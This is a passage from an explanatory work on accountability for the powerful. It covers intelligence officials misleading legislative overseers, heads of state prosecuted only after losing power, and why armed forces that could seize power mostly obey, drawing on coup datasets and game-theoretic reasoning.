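In February 1973 senators asked Richard Helms, who had just stepped down after more than six years as CIA director, whether the agency had tried to overthrow Chile's government or passed money to opponents of its president, Salvador Allende. He said no to both. In fact, Nixon had ordered the CIA in 1970 to keep Allende from taking office, and the agency had spent millions of dollars opposing him.

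The Church Committee's work helped reveal the truth. In 1977 Helms pleaded no contest to two misdemeanour charges of failing to testify fully. The judge told him he stood before the court in disgrace, fined him $2,000 and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. Helms said he had been caught between his duty to testify and his oath to protect secrets, and called the conviction a badge of honour. Retired colleagues raised the money for his fine.

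The Justice Department settled for a plea from Helms partly because a trial might have exposed more secrets. An agent with secrets can lower its chance of conviction even after everyone knows what it did. Helms's secrecy also kept him the goodwill of the people he cared about, so he escaped much of the informal punishment that Nagin thinks makes arrest a deterrent. In 1980 Congress passed a law to help courts handle classified evidence, which made the threat of exposing secrets less effective against prosecutors.

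On March 12, 2013, forty years after Helms testified, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". The NSA was collecting records of nearly all calls made through some of the country's largest phone companies. Wyden knew this because he sat on the intelligence committee. His staff had sent Clapper's office the question the day before, and afterwards gave Clapper a chance to correct his answer. Clapper didn't correct it publicly, and Wyden couldn't contradict him without revealing classified information.

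In June, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a court order for the phone records. Clapper first said he had given the least untruthful answer he could in public. He later apologised to the committee and said he had been thinking of a different programme. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, but Wyden had asked about a secret in an open hearing, where any honest answer would have been awkward. Prosecutors never charged Clapper, and he stayed in office until January 2017.

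A government privacy board found no case in which the bulk collection programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law didn't authorise the programme, and a month later Congress ended it. Wyden had known the facts that led to this result for years, and he and a few colleagues had been hinting at them in public since at least 2011.

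### The CIA and the committee's computers

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons and subjected some of them to waterboarding, sleep deprivation and other harsh methods. In 2005 it destroyed videotapes of interrogations. According to Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture* (2014), the Senate intelligence committee voted 14 to 1 for a full review of the detention programme after evidence emerged that the CIA had misled the committee about it and had destroyed the tapes over White House objections.

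Committee staff spent more than five years reviewing about 6.3 million pages of documents, at a cost of 40 million dollars, according to KEYT. They concluded that the harsh methods were not an effective way to get accurate information and were far more brutal than the CIA had told policymakers. The full report is about 6,700 pages long and remains classified. On December 9, 2014, Feinstein announced the release of a summary of about 500 pages (Feinstein 2014, *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*).

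The staff had to work on computers in a building the CIA provided. They found an internal CIA review that, according to Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chairman, agreed with some of their harshest findings. The agency suspected that the staff had obtained the review improperly, so it searched the part of the network reserved for them. When Feinstein accused the CIA of this search in March 2014, its director, John Brennan, denied that the agency had hacked the Senate. In July the CIA's own inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and Brennan apologised. The Justice Department declined to investigate either side. A review board appointed by Brennan then recommended no punishment because it judged that the employees had acted reasonably given unclear rules.

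The CIA's defenders disputed the study. Time reported that current and former officials told the press the programme had produced much of the information used against al-Qaeda's leaders. Republican senators on the committee cited Brennan's earlier view that the study was "a prosecutor's brief" (MPR News, *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program*, 2014). The committee's staff had interviewed no CIA officers, partly because a criminal investigation was under way. This weakens the study, although millions of the agency's documents are good evidence of what it had told others. Brennan later said nobody could know whether the harsh methods had caused detainees to give useful information.

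The criminal investigation produced no charges over the programme. The prosecutor, John Durham, declined to charge anyone for destroying the tapes, reviewed the treatment of 101 detainees and fully investigated two deaths. In 2012 the Justice Department closed both cases for lack of admissible evidence. It had already promised not to prosecute interrogators who followed its legal advice in good faith, and the CIA had such advice in writing for many of its methods. But prosecutors did charge John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had spoken publicly about waterboarding, with disclosing a covert colleague's name to a reporter. He pleaded guilty and received 30 months in prison. Governments have good reason to protect the names of their spies, but others in the agency who were considering raising an alarm could see that Kiriakou went to prison while no one was charged over the programme itself.

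### Britain's detainee inquiry

Britain's equivalent is the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament. In 2007 it found no evidence that British agencies had been complicit in American *rendition*, the secret transfer of prisoners between countries outside normal legal procedures. Parliament strengthened the committee's powers in 2013, though ministers can still withhold information from it.

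In June 2018 the committee published two reports with different findings. After reading some 40,000 documents, it had found 232 cases in which British officers went on supplying questions or intelligence to other countries' services after they knew or suspected that prisoners were being mistreated, and 13 in which officers saw mistreatment themselves. But the prime minister, Theresa May, wouldn't let it question officers who had held junior posts at the time, who were the ones who had been with the prisoners. The committee said it had reluctantly ended its inquiry early because of these restrictions.

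May replied that the officers had worked in a new and difficult environment that some were unprepared for. The committee partly agreed, and found no sign of a deliberate policy of ignoring mistreatment. The government issued stricter rules for dealing with foreign services in 2019 but refused to hold a judge-led inquiry.

One of the best-known British cases came to light by accident. After Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, human rights researchers found letters in an abandoned office in Tripoli showing that Britain had helped deliver one of his opponents, Abdel Hakim Belhaj, and Belhaj's pregnant wife to Libya. Belhaj sued, and Britain apologised in 2018. Prosecutors decided there was too little evidence to charge anyone. Britain's Parliament is legally supreme and its committee had some of the agencies' own records, but the letters were found only because Gaddafi's government collapsed.

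### What has closed the gap

Legislatures have had real successes in oversight despite the information gap, most of which began with a leak. The Church Committee, the debate over wiretapping and the end of bulk phone record collection all followed unauthorised disclosures to the press. But a leak doesn't establish much by itself. The Church Committee and the detention study also had large staffs who could compare original documents with what officials had said. In 2015 Congress limited government interrogators to methods listed in an army manual. President Obama had imposed the same limit by executive order in 2009, but a later president could have revoked that order without Congress.

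Congress can stop a covert operation by cutting off its funds if it knows where the money is going. After the press reported a secret CIA war in Angola, Congress cut off the funds in the winter of 1975–76, and the CIA's operation ended. Officials can get around such a ban as long as nobody finds out, as Reagan's staff did by arranging private funding for Nicaragua's rebels.

Inspectors general, who investigate an agency from inside, rely less on leaks because they can demand its files. A 2004 report by the CIA's inspector general criticised the interrogation programme years before the Senate study, and a later inspector general confirmed that the CIA had searched the committee's computers.

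The Senate's inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 election succeeded with less conflict. Zegart praised it to Farrell as a rare bipartisan success. But it mainly examined a foreign government's conduct, so American agencies had less to lose by cooperating than they did when the subject was detention.

Several of these safeguards weakened in 2025. In January President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors general. Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the privacy board that had reviewed the phone records programme, which left it without enough members to issue official reports. In February 2026, according to press reports, the Gang of Eight received a whistleblower's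 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. The whistleblower had filed it with an inspector general the previous May, so the overseers couldn't judge it for themselves for more than eight months. Gabbard's office called the accusations baseless and denied obstructing the complaint.

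## Heads of state who answer for crimes only after losing power

A president may not need to hide his crimes, because the police and prosecutors who would act on the evidence usually work for him. In a speech in 2018, President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines said that his only sin was extrajudicial killings. His spokesman said he hadn't meant it literally. Police arrested Duterte in 2025, almost three years after he left office.

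### How office protects its holder

A prosecutor who wants to punish a sitting leader needs investigators, a judge willing to sign warrants and armed officers willing to carry them out. If any of them refuses, the case stops. Leaders can often appoint allies to these jobs and dismiss anyone who pursues a case against them, so their risk of punishment depends mainly on whether they lose power.

If a leader has a 20 percent chance of losing power over the next few years, and courts convict 30 percent of fallen leaders like him, his risk of conviction is 6 percent. He can reduce that risk further by rigging an election or jailing a rival, so the threat of punishment may give him a reason to commit new crimes.

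International law also protects a sitting leader from foreign courts. In April 2000 a Belgian magistrate issued an arrest warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, over speeches that had allegedly incited attacks on Tutsis. Congo took Belgium to the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states. In *Arrest Warrant of 11 April 2000* (2002), the judges ruled 13 to 3 that Belgium had violated his immunity. They reasoned that a foreign minister can't travel and negotiate freely if other countries might arrest him. The immunity therefore covers private as well as official acts, and the judges found no exception for war crimes or crimes against humanity. Heads of state and heads of government have the same protection.

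The judges said that immunity does not mean impunity. A minister's own country can try him or waive his immunity. Once he leaves office, foreign courts can try him for what he did before or after his term, and for private acts during it. Some international courts can try him at any time. But a head of state who controls his government has little to fear from its courts and is unlikely to waive his own immunity. International courts have no police, so they must ask governments to make arrests.

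Domestic law can also protect heads of state from prosecution. In *Trump v. United States*, the US Supreme Court considered charges that Donald Trump had tried to overturn the 2020 election while he was president. The court ruled by 6 votes to 3 that presidents have absolute immunity when they use powers that the Constitution gives to them alone, at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts, and no immunity for unofficial acts (Han, 2024, *The Supreme Court Rules on Presidential Immunity*).

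Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that presidents need this protection to act forcefully, and that without it each administration might prosecute the last. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Constitution's text contains no such immunity. In her view, a president who ordered navy commandos to kill a political rival would now be safe from prosecution. She also objected to barring prosecutors from using a president's official acts as evidence about his private ones. According to ABC News' *Sotomayor's dissent*, Roberts accused the dissenters of fearmongering.

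Roberts was right that prosecutions can be abused. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, a former president of Brazil, spent 580 days in jail for corruption before the courts annulled his convictions, and later returned to office. Fisher wrote in the *New York Times* that prosecuting former leaders can harm democracies as well as protect them. But the court gave its strongest protection to acts that only a president can commit, including some of the most dangerous. It treated Trump's discussions with the Justice Department as absolutely immune, although controlling prosecutors is one of the main ways a president could escape punishment.

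The justices sent Trump's case back to the lower courts to decide which of his acts were official. It never came to trial, because he won the 2024 election and the Justice Department does not prosecute sitting presidents.

Leaders who expect to lose power may try to protect themselves from prosecution. *Prosecuting Heads of State* (Lutz and Reiger, 2009) describes how Latin American rulers used decrees, laws and referendums to give themselves amnesty. In 1978 Augusto Pinochet's military government in Chile granted an amnesty that covered most of its killings.

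Pinochet also used threats. In 1989, shortly before handing over the presidency, he warned that the rule of law would end if anyone touched one of his men. He stayed on as army commander. In 1993, while officials were investigating payments the army had made to his son, soldiers in combat gear appeared in central Santiago, and the government later dropped the case. In terms of the enforcement condition, Pinochet had made punishing his family worse for the new government than letting the matter pass.

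### How many leaders have faced charges

Lutz and Reiger count at least 67 current or former leaders charged with serious human rights violations or other abuses of power since 1990, compared with only a handful before then. Open Society Foundations' *The Era of Accountability* (2009) puts the total at 69 by April of that year. The count includes only leaders who faced formal charges. After Belgium passed a law in 1993 that let its courts hear cases from anywhere, victims filed complaints against Saddam Hussein, Fidel Castro and many others, but most never got beyond an early investigation.

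Da Ros and Gehrke found in *Convicting Politicians for Corruption* that corruption convictions of former heads of government have risen substantially since 2000. *Prosecuting the Powerful*, a 2025 article based on a dataset of leaders prosecuted by their own governments, concludes that such prosecutions are normal and healthy in advanced democracies. They are still unusual, given that more than 2,000 people led a government for at least a year between 1946 and 2020.

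Some of these datasets can't show how often courts punish sitting leaders. The one described in BridgeGap's *Heads of Government Convicted of Crimes*, for example, includes only leaders convicted after they left office. But courts with international judges have charged so few sitting leaders that a short list can cover the main cases.

| Leader charged while in power | Year | What happened next |
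|---|---|---|
| Slobodan Milošević, Yugoslavia | 1999 | Lost power in 2000, handed over in 2001 |
| Charles Taylor, Liberia | 2003 | Resigned two months after the charges became public, arrested in 2006 |
| Ramush Haradinaj, Kosovo | 2005 | Resigned and surrendered within days, later acquitted |
| Omar al-Bashir, Sudan | 2009 | Stayed in power until the army removed him in 2019, then jailed in Sudan |
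| Muammar Gaddafi, Libya | 2011 | Killed by rebels four months later |
| Hashim Thaçi, Kosovo | 2020 | Resigned and went to The Hague to face trial |
| Vladimir Putin (Russia), Benjamin Netanyahu (Israel), Hibatullah Akhundzada (Afghanistan), Min Aung Hlaing (Myanmar) | 2023 or later | Still in power in late November 2026 |

Head Topics' *Rodrigo Duterte trial opens at ICC over 85 murders in drug war* (2026) is the source for the last row. Of the ten leaders, only Haradinaj and Thaçi went to court promptly, and both resigned first. Kosovo relied on NATO troops for its security and on Western governments for much of its diplomatic support, so its leaders had a lot to lose by refusing.

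### From crime to courtroom

The next table gives the main dates for seven leaders, including three whose cases were still open in early December 2026.

| Leader | Alleged crimes | Lost power | Arrested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augusto Pinochet, Chile | 1973–1990 | 1990 | 1998 | Died in 2006 without a verdict |
| Hissène Habré, Chad | 1982–1990 | 1990 | 2013 | Life sentence in 2016 |
| Slobodan Milošević | 1991–1999 | 2000 | 2001 | Died in 2006 during his trial |
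| Charles Taylor | 1996–2002 | 2003 | 2006 | 50 years, in 2012 |
| Rodrigo Duterte | 2013–2018 | 2022 | 2025 | On trial |
| Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil | 2021–2023 | End of 2022 | 2025 | 27 years and 3 months, may be reduced |
| Yoon Suk-yeol, South Korea | 2024–2025 | Suspended in December 2024 | January 2025 | Seven years (final), life sentence under appeal |

Pinochet gave up command of the army in March 1998 and became a senator for life, which gave him immunity in Chile. That October, British police arrested him at the request of a Spanish judge in a London clinic, where his soldiers could not protect him. Britain's highest court ruled that former heads of state had no immunity for torture committed from December 1988 onward, because by then Britain, Chile and Spain had all ratified the convention against it. The ruling therefore covered only about the last fifteen months of his seventeen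 years in power. Britain sent him home in 2000 because of his poor health. Chile's courts, which had convicted nobody of his rank, then removed his immunity, and a judge charged him.

Habré's case shows that a ruler who loses power may still escape trial if another government protects him. A truth commission in Chad estimated that his regime had killed 40,000 people. When rebels overthrew him in 1990, he moved to Senegal and lived there undisturbed for almost a decade. A Senegalese judge charged him in 2000, but higher courts threw out the case. His victims kept campaigning, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice ordered Senegal to try or extradite him. Senegal had just elected a new president, whose government set up a special court with the African Union.

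Milošević and Taylor faced charges while they were still in power. A United Nations tribunal indicted Milošević in May 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians. Some diplomats had feared that the indictment would prevent a settlement, but he accepted terms for withdrawing his forces from Kosovo less than two weeks later. He remained president for another sixteen months, until he lost an election and crowds forced him to accept the result. Serbia's new government sent him to The Hague in June 2001, after the United States made aid depend on cooperation with the tribunal.

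Taylor was attending peace talks in Ghana in June 2003 when a court for Sierra Leone announced that it had charged him with backing rebels who murdered and mutilated civilians there. Ghana let him fly home. Two months later, as other rebels attacked his capital and foreign governments pressed him to leave, he resigned and accepted asylum in Nigeria. Nigeria gave him up in 2006 after Liberia's newly elected president asked for him.

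The indictments made both men harder for other governments to deal with, and meant that a case was ready when they lost power. But neither man was arrested while in power. Their arrests required an electoral defeat in one country and a rebellion in the other, followed in both by foreign pressure.

### Duterte and Bolsonaro

Duterte tried to escape the International Criminal Court (ICC), which prosecutes individuals, by withdrawing the Philippines from the treaty that created it. According to MindaNews' *Duterte’s trial at the ICC starts on November 30, 2026* (2026), he ordered the withdrawal in March 2018 and it took effect a year later. ICC judges have allowed the case to proceed for killings committed before then.

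Rodrigo Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had been elected alongside Duterte's daughter Sara and at first refused to help the International Criminal Court. After the two families fell out, police arrested Duterte at Manila's airport on March 11, 2025, and he was on a plane to The Hague that night. His trial opened on November 30, 2026, and he pleaded not guilty to three counts of crimes against humanity. His lawyers say there was no state policy of murder. Interaksyon's *Duterte denies crimes against humanity charges at ICC trial* (2026) reports that a verdict is unlikely before 2028.

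The United States, which is not a member of the court, has imposed sanctions on it and on some of its staff. The Los Angeles Times' *Former Philippines President Duterte pleads not guilty to crimes against humanity* (2026) quotes the American aim to dismantle the court "brick by brick". Judges and prosecutors now have to consider what might happen to them if they enforce the rules, like the players in experiments who faced retaliation.

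Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election to Lula in October 2022. A week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. In September 2025 the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of leading a plot to stay in power. He has been under house arrest since March 2026 because of his health.

Bolsonaro's punishment still depends on politics. In December 2025, Congress passed a law that reduces sentences for coup crimes. Lula vetoed it, and Congress overrode him by 318 votes to 144 in the lower house and 49 to 24 in the Senate, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Court Tests Law Cutting Coup Terms* (2026). Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who had handled Bolsonaro's case, then suspended the law. In November the leaders of both chambers met Moraes and asked him to let the case about the law move forward. Infobae's *El Supremo fallará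 en diciembre sobre la ley que reduce penas* (2026) notes that upholding the law would weaken the opposition's arguments for impeaching Supreme Court judges, chiefly Moraes.

The full court began voting on December 4. O Liberal's *No STF, Toffoli acompanha Moraes para validar a Lei da Dosimetria* (2026) reports that the first two judges, including Moraes, voted to uphold the law. The article estimates that Bolsonaro's sentence could fall to about 20 years. Calculations quoted by Infobae suggest he might spend a little over two years in closed prison instead of seven.

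Jair Bolsonaro's son Flávio ran for president in October 2026 and, as La Nación's *El bolsonarismo gana fuerza en el Congreso de Brasil* (2026) reports, promised to push for a pardon for his father. Lula beat him narrowly, with just over 51 percent of the vote. A leader who plans a coup can therefore expect even a long sentence to last only as long as his opponents keep winning elections.

### Does the threat of trial make leaders behave better or cling to power?

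Fallen dictators once retired comfortably abroad, but since Pinochet's arrest in London, leaders who have committed atrocities can no longer count on that. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric argues in *The Justice Dilemma* (2020) that the threat of prosecution deters some leaders from committing atrocities, but also leads those who have already committed them to prolong civil wars rather than go into exile.

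A hypothetical example shows how one threat can have both effects. Suppose rebels are closing in on a ruler. If he fights, he has a 40 percent chance of keeping an office worth 10 to him, and otherwise he loses everything, so fighting is worth 4. Safe exile is worth 6, so he leaves. But if a court may pursue him abroad for atrocities, exile may be worth only 3, so he stays and fights.

Exile is still worth 6 to a ruler who has committed no atrocities. If he expects to end up cornered, he knows that ordering a massacre would reduce his best option from 6 to 4, the value of fighting. He will hold back if he has less than 2 to gain from the massacre. Making exile safe for everyone would remove this reason for restraint, but denying safety to the guilty prolongs the wars of rulers who commit atrocities anyway.

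Krcmaric found that before 1998, leaders went into exile at about the same rate whether or not they were responsible for atrocities. Since then, leaders responsible for atrocities have been about six times less likely to go into exile. He also found that such leaders now fight longer civil wars, and that leaders in general have become less likely to begin mass killings.

Other studies partly support each half of the argument. Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons's *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016) linked the court's involvement to fewer deliberate killings of civilians by governments, and by rebels who wanted recognition. Alyssa Prorok's *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice* (2017) found that civil wars were less likely to end while the court was pursuing a case, especially where leaders had little to fear from courts at home. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright's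 *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival* (2015) found that prosecutions in neighbouring countries made democracy less likely in dictatorships built around one man, but not in other dictatorships. A personal ruler who loses office lacks the protection that a ruling party can give its members after a transition.

The evidence on exile seems stronger than the evidence on deterrence, because Krcmaric can compare guilty and innocent leaders in the same period. Mass killing may have declined for other reasons, such as the end of the Cold War. Governments also choose whether to join the ICC, and those least inclined to kill civilians may be the most willing to join.

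A promise of safety could persuade a guilty leader to leave office. The Conversation's *Why many countries have prosecuted former leaders* argues that impunity kept Mexico stable during its move to democracy in the 1990s because it eased the ruling party's fear of prosecution, though corruption flourished. But such promises, like a ruler's promises to his captains, can be broken. Nigeria sheltered Taylor for less than three years, which gives other leaders reason to doubt similar offers.

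### Leaders charged or removed while in office

Yoon's case comes closest to being an exception. He declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024, and sent troops to South Korea's parliament. Lawmakers got past the troops and voted within hours to end martial law. The constitution shields a president from most criminal charges, but not from insurrection.

Parliament needed 200 of its 300 votes to impeach Yoon, and the opposition had 192. A first attempt failed on December 7 because almost all of his party stayed away. A week later 204 members voted to impeach, including at least 12 from his own party, and his powers passed to an acting president. Investigators came to arrest him on January 3, but his guards blocked them. They returned on January 15 with a much larger force, most of the guards stood aside, and Yoon became the first sitting South Korean president to be arrested.

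South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol had already lost command of the government when the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. A court sentenced him to life in prison for rebellion in February 2026. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that a separate seven-year sentence became final in July, partly for using his guards to resist arrest. According to Anews' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026), an appeals court will rule on the life sentence on January 26, 2027.

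In Guatemala in 2015, prosecutors and a United Nations-backed commission accused President Otto Pérez Molina of running a customs fraud. The commission's foreign head did not depend on Pérez Molina for his job, and investigators had recorded thousands of phone calls. After months of mass protests, Congress voted unanimously to remove the president's immunity. He resigned and was in custody within two days. His successor, Jimmy Morales, ended the commission's mandate after it began investigating him.

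Netanyahu is a clearer exception because his trial for bribery, fraud and breach of trust began in May 2020, while he was prime minister. He denies the charges. Israeli law lets a prime minister stay in office until a conviction is final, and Netanyahu was still prime minister more than six years after the trial opened. The attorney general who charged him could act independently, even though Netanyahu's own government had appointed him. In 2025 the cabinet voted to dismiss a later attorney general, but the Supreme Court blocked the dismissal.

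Uhuru Kenyatta was already facing ICC charges over election violence when Kenyans elected him president in 2013. He attended a hearing in The Hague the next year. The prosecutor dropped the case two months later, complaining that Kenya's government had withheld evidence and that witnesses had been bribed or intimidated. Kenyatta denied wrongdoing.

The institutions that acted against Yoon, Pérez Molina and Netanyahu included officials the leader could not easily replace. Yoon and Pérez Molina also lost the support of legislators who had protected them. None of the three had an armed force that was personally loyal to him and willing to fight for him. Power that comes from an office is easier to take away than power that comes from a private army, so these leaders remained in rough parity with those institutions, unlike Taylor, a former warlord.

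### Leaders who never reach a court

Studies of prosecuted leaders leave out those who never lost power. Stalin, Mao and Kim Il-sung all died in office. Others escaped into exile, like Idi Amin of Uganda, who died in Saudi Arabia in 2003 without standing trial. Looking only at the leaders in Lutz and Reiger's count would lead someone to overestimate how often rulers answer for their crimes.

The omission also hides successful deterrence, since a president who decides against a massacre because he fears prison gives nobody a reason to charge him. To measure the threat properly, researchers would need a list of all leaders, including those who committed no crimes, with a record of what each did and what happened to him. The list would include Hafez al-Assad, whose forces killed thousands in the Syrian city of Hama in 1982. He died as president in 2000, and his son succeeded him.

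## Why armed forces that could seize power mostly obey

Omar al-Bashir governed Sudan for ten years under an international arrest warrant before his own generals removed him. He had taken power in a coup in 1989. Every government with an army runs this risk, because soldiers have the tanks and a president's bodyguards are usually soldiers or police. But some armies, including those of India and the United States, have never overthrown the national government. Armies are therefore the hardest case for the idea that people behave well because others could overpower them.

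In *Right or Wrong?*, Peter Feaver (2025) writes that a country needs armed forces strong enough to protect it and obedient enough not to threaten it. Keeping the army weak makes a coup harder but an invasion easier. Officers know more about war than the politicians who command them, but the main rule in democracies, as Feaver puts it, is that civilians "have the right to be wrong".

A government can't rely on ordinary punishment to keep its armed forces obedient, because it needs soldiers to punish other soldiers. In 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly opposed his policy in the Korean War. Crowds cheered MacArthur when he came home, but the army took orders from his replacement. Truman could enforce the dismissal only because the other generals accepted it.

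### How often coups happen

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the head of government. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts in 94 countries, 227 of them successful.

| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Share that succeeded |
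|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |

Coup attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and then became less common, though 12 of the last 18 in the data succeeded. *Coups and regimes*, which uses a later version of the dataset, counts 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years, or about one per country every 25 years. Some countries had far more than others, including Bolivia, with 23, and Venezuela, where all 13 failed.

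Coup totals depend on the definition. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* includes conspiracies and lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026.

The success rate of one half probably overstates a typical ambitious officer's chances, because those who expected to fail mostly never tried. Powell and Thyne also exclude leaders who seize extra powers for themselves. An army that helps a president do this therefore appears obedient in the data, even though its obedience makes the abuse possible.

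### Joining the side that will win

In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a *coordination game*, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. Officers mostly want to avoid being on the losing side, so each tries to guess which side the rest will join. Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts.

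Consider a colonel who must choose between the plotters and the government, with invented payoffs. Backing the winner is worth 10 to him and backing the loser is worth −20, since he may go to prison or die. Let p be the chance that the coup succeeds, and let v be the value he places on staying loyal, whatever happens. Joining the coup is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), and staying loyal is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p + v. He joins if

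p > (30 + v)/60.

An officer who doesn't care who governs (v = 0) joins the coup if it is more likely than not to succeed. A mild preference for the government (v = 2) raises this threshold only to about 53 percent. His decision therefore depends mostly on what he expects other officers to do. They are making the same calculation about him, so the side that everyone expects to win will win.

Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. According to Australian Outlook, Singh uses "making a fact" to describe how they bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that plotters often seize the main radio station because a broadcast reaches every barracks at once and each listener knows the others have heard it.

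Singh also found that coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. A general can call the other commanders to a meeting and tell them the matter is settled, while a sergeant can't. But generals also command more troops, so we would expect the same pattern if force decided the outcome.

The failure of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev is harder to explain by force. The plotters included the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the secret police. They sent tanks into Moscow. But the hands of the man they had named acting president trembled at their televised press conference, and that evening's news showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, standing on a tank and calling for resistance. Commanders hesitated, and the coup collapsed on the third day.

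The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* accepts that soldiers in the middle of a coup can't easily tell who is winning. But it objects that in one of Singh's cases officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, so loyalty seems to have mattered more than messages. The colonel's calculation allows for loyalty. If v is 20, he won't join unless the chance of success exceeds 83 percent, and if v is 30 or more, he won't join at all. Singh's account works best where most officers have weak loyalties, and it doesn't explain why some armies have strong ones.

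### Setting one force against another

Many rulers use *counterbalancing* rather than rely on loyalty. They divide armed force among separate bodies, such as a presidential guard, an armed police force and a militia, so that none can take over without the others. Plotters then have to win over or defeat people outside the army's chain of command, who may lose their privileges if the ruler falls.

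Erica De Bruin tested this in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on security forces in 110 countries over about fifty years. She found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. But counterbalancing did not seem to discourage attempts, and creating a new force made an attempt more likely in the following year, because regular soldiers resented their rivals or feared losing influence. Counterbalancing also made coups more likely to grow into civil wars, since the rival forces had reasons to keep fighting. In terms of the square law, it meant that plotters faced another army when they might otherwise have faced only the ruler and his bodyguards.

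Niger has recently seen both the benefits and the drawbacks of a presidential guard. In July 2023, General Abdourahamane Tiani, who had led the Presidential Guard for twelve years, used it to depose Mohamed Bazoum, the elected president it was meant to protect. According to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches*, the guard then received the best equipment and the safest postings, while regular units fighting jihadists ran short of ammunition and reinforcements.

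On the night of August 28, 2026, soldiers attacked the presidential palace, the airport and the state television station in Niamey, Niger's capital. Television went off the air for just over an hour. The guard retook the air base the next evening with help from Africa Corps, a Russian paramilitary force, according to allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes*. The mutineers' demands were unclear at first, but observers attribute the revolt to anger among front-line troops. Powell and Thyne tentatively added it to their dataset as a coup attempt.

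Counterbalancing saved Tiani that night, but it had also helped cause the grievance, and he still needed foreign soldiers. Divided armies also tend to fight worse against foreign enemies. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) traces poor performance in several wars to rulers' measures to prevent coups, such as restricting training and promoting officers for loyalty.

### Professional officers

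Samuel Huntington, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), thought a government could avoid this trade-off by making its officers more professional. Under what he called *objective control*, officers get wide freedom in military matters, stay out of politics, and obey because they see obedience as part of their job. The sociologist Morris Janowitz agreed that professionalism was important but wanted officers to have closer ties to civilian society. *Janowitz and Huntington—Better Together* notes the criticism that Huntington's clean division between military and civilian matters encourages wishful thinking in practice.

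Professional pride can also lead officers to disobey. Samuel Finer pointed out in *The Man on Horseback* (1962) that they may come to see themselves as servants of the nation rather than of the government of the day. If they think the government is ruining the nation, they may feel a duty to remove it.

Chile's army had a reputation for professionalism and for staying out of politics. In 1970 its commander, René Schneider, insisted that the army would respect the constitutional choice of a president. Plotters who wanted to keep Salvador Allende out of office killed Schneider while trying to kidnap him, and the army still let Allende take power. The army's commitment to staying out of politics broke down over the next three years, amid economic crisis and political conflict. In 1973 Schneider's successor, Carlos Prats, resigned after losing the support of his fellow generals. Augusto Pinochet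 replaced him and joined a coup less than three weeks later.

Norms and expectations also support each other. A colonel who privately favours a coup won't suggest it if he thinks his colleagues would be appalled and report him. An army can therefore remain obedient even if many of its officers aren't deeply committed to civilian rule, as long as each believes the others are. Outsiders can't easily tell such an army from one in which nearly everyone is committed, because both behave the same way until somebody tests them.

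### Pay, supplies and clerks

Soldiers depend on civilians for their wages, food, fuel and ammunition. This gives a government some leverage over them, but less than it seems, because an army that seizes power also seizes the treasury. Some armies also have their own income. Myanmar's army, which took power in 2021, owns large businesses.

Coup leaders depend on civilians even more after they seize power, because they then have to run the country. In March 1920, mutinous troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, as chancellor of Germany. Senior army officers refused to send soldiers against them. But a general strike stopped trains and cut off power and water, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him money. The strikers and officials couldn't have defeated his troops in a street fight, but they made it impossible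 for him to govern, and he fled after four days.

Strikes don't always work, since soldiers can arrest or shoot strikers, and a government funded by oil or foreign aid needs the work of fewer citizens. The strike against Kapp may not have been decisive, since he also failed to win over most of the army. Even so, a ruler who relies on force still depends on the work of many people outside the army.

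### Parity inside the army

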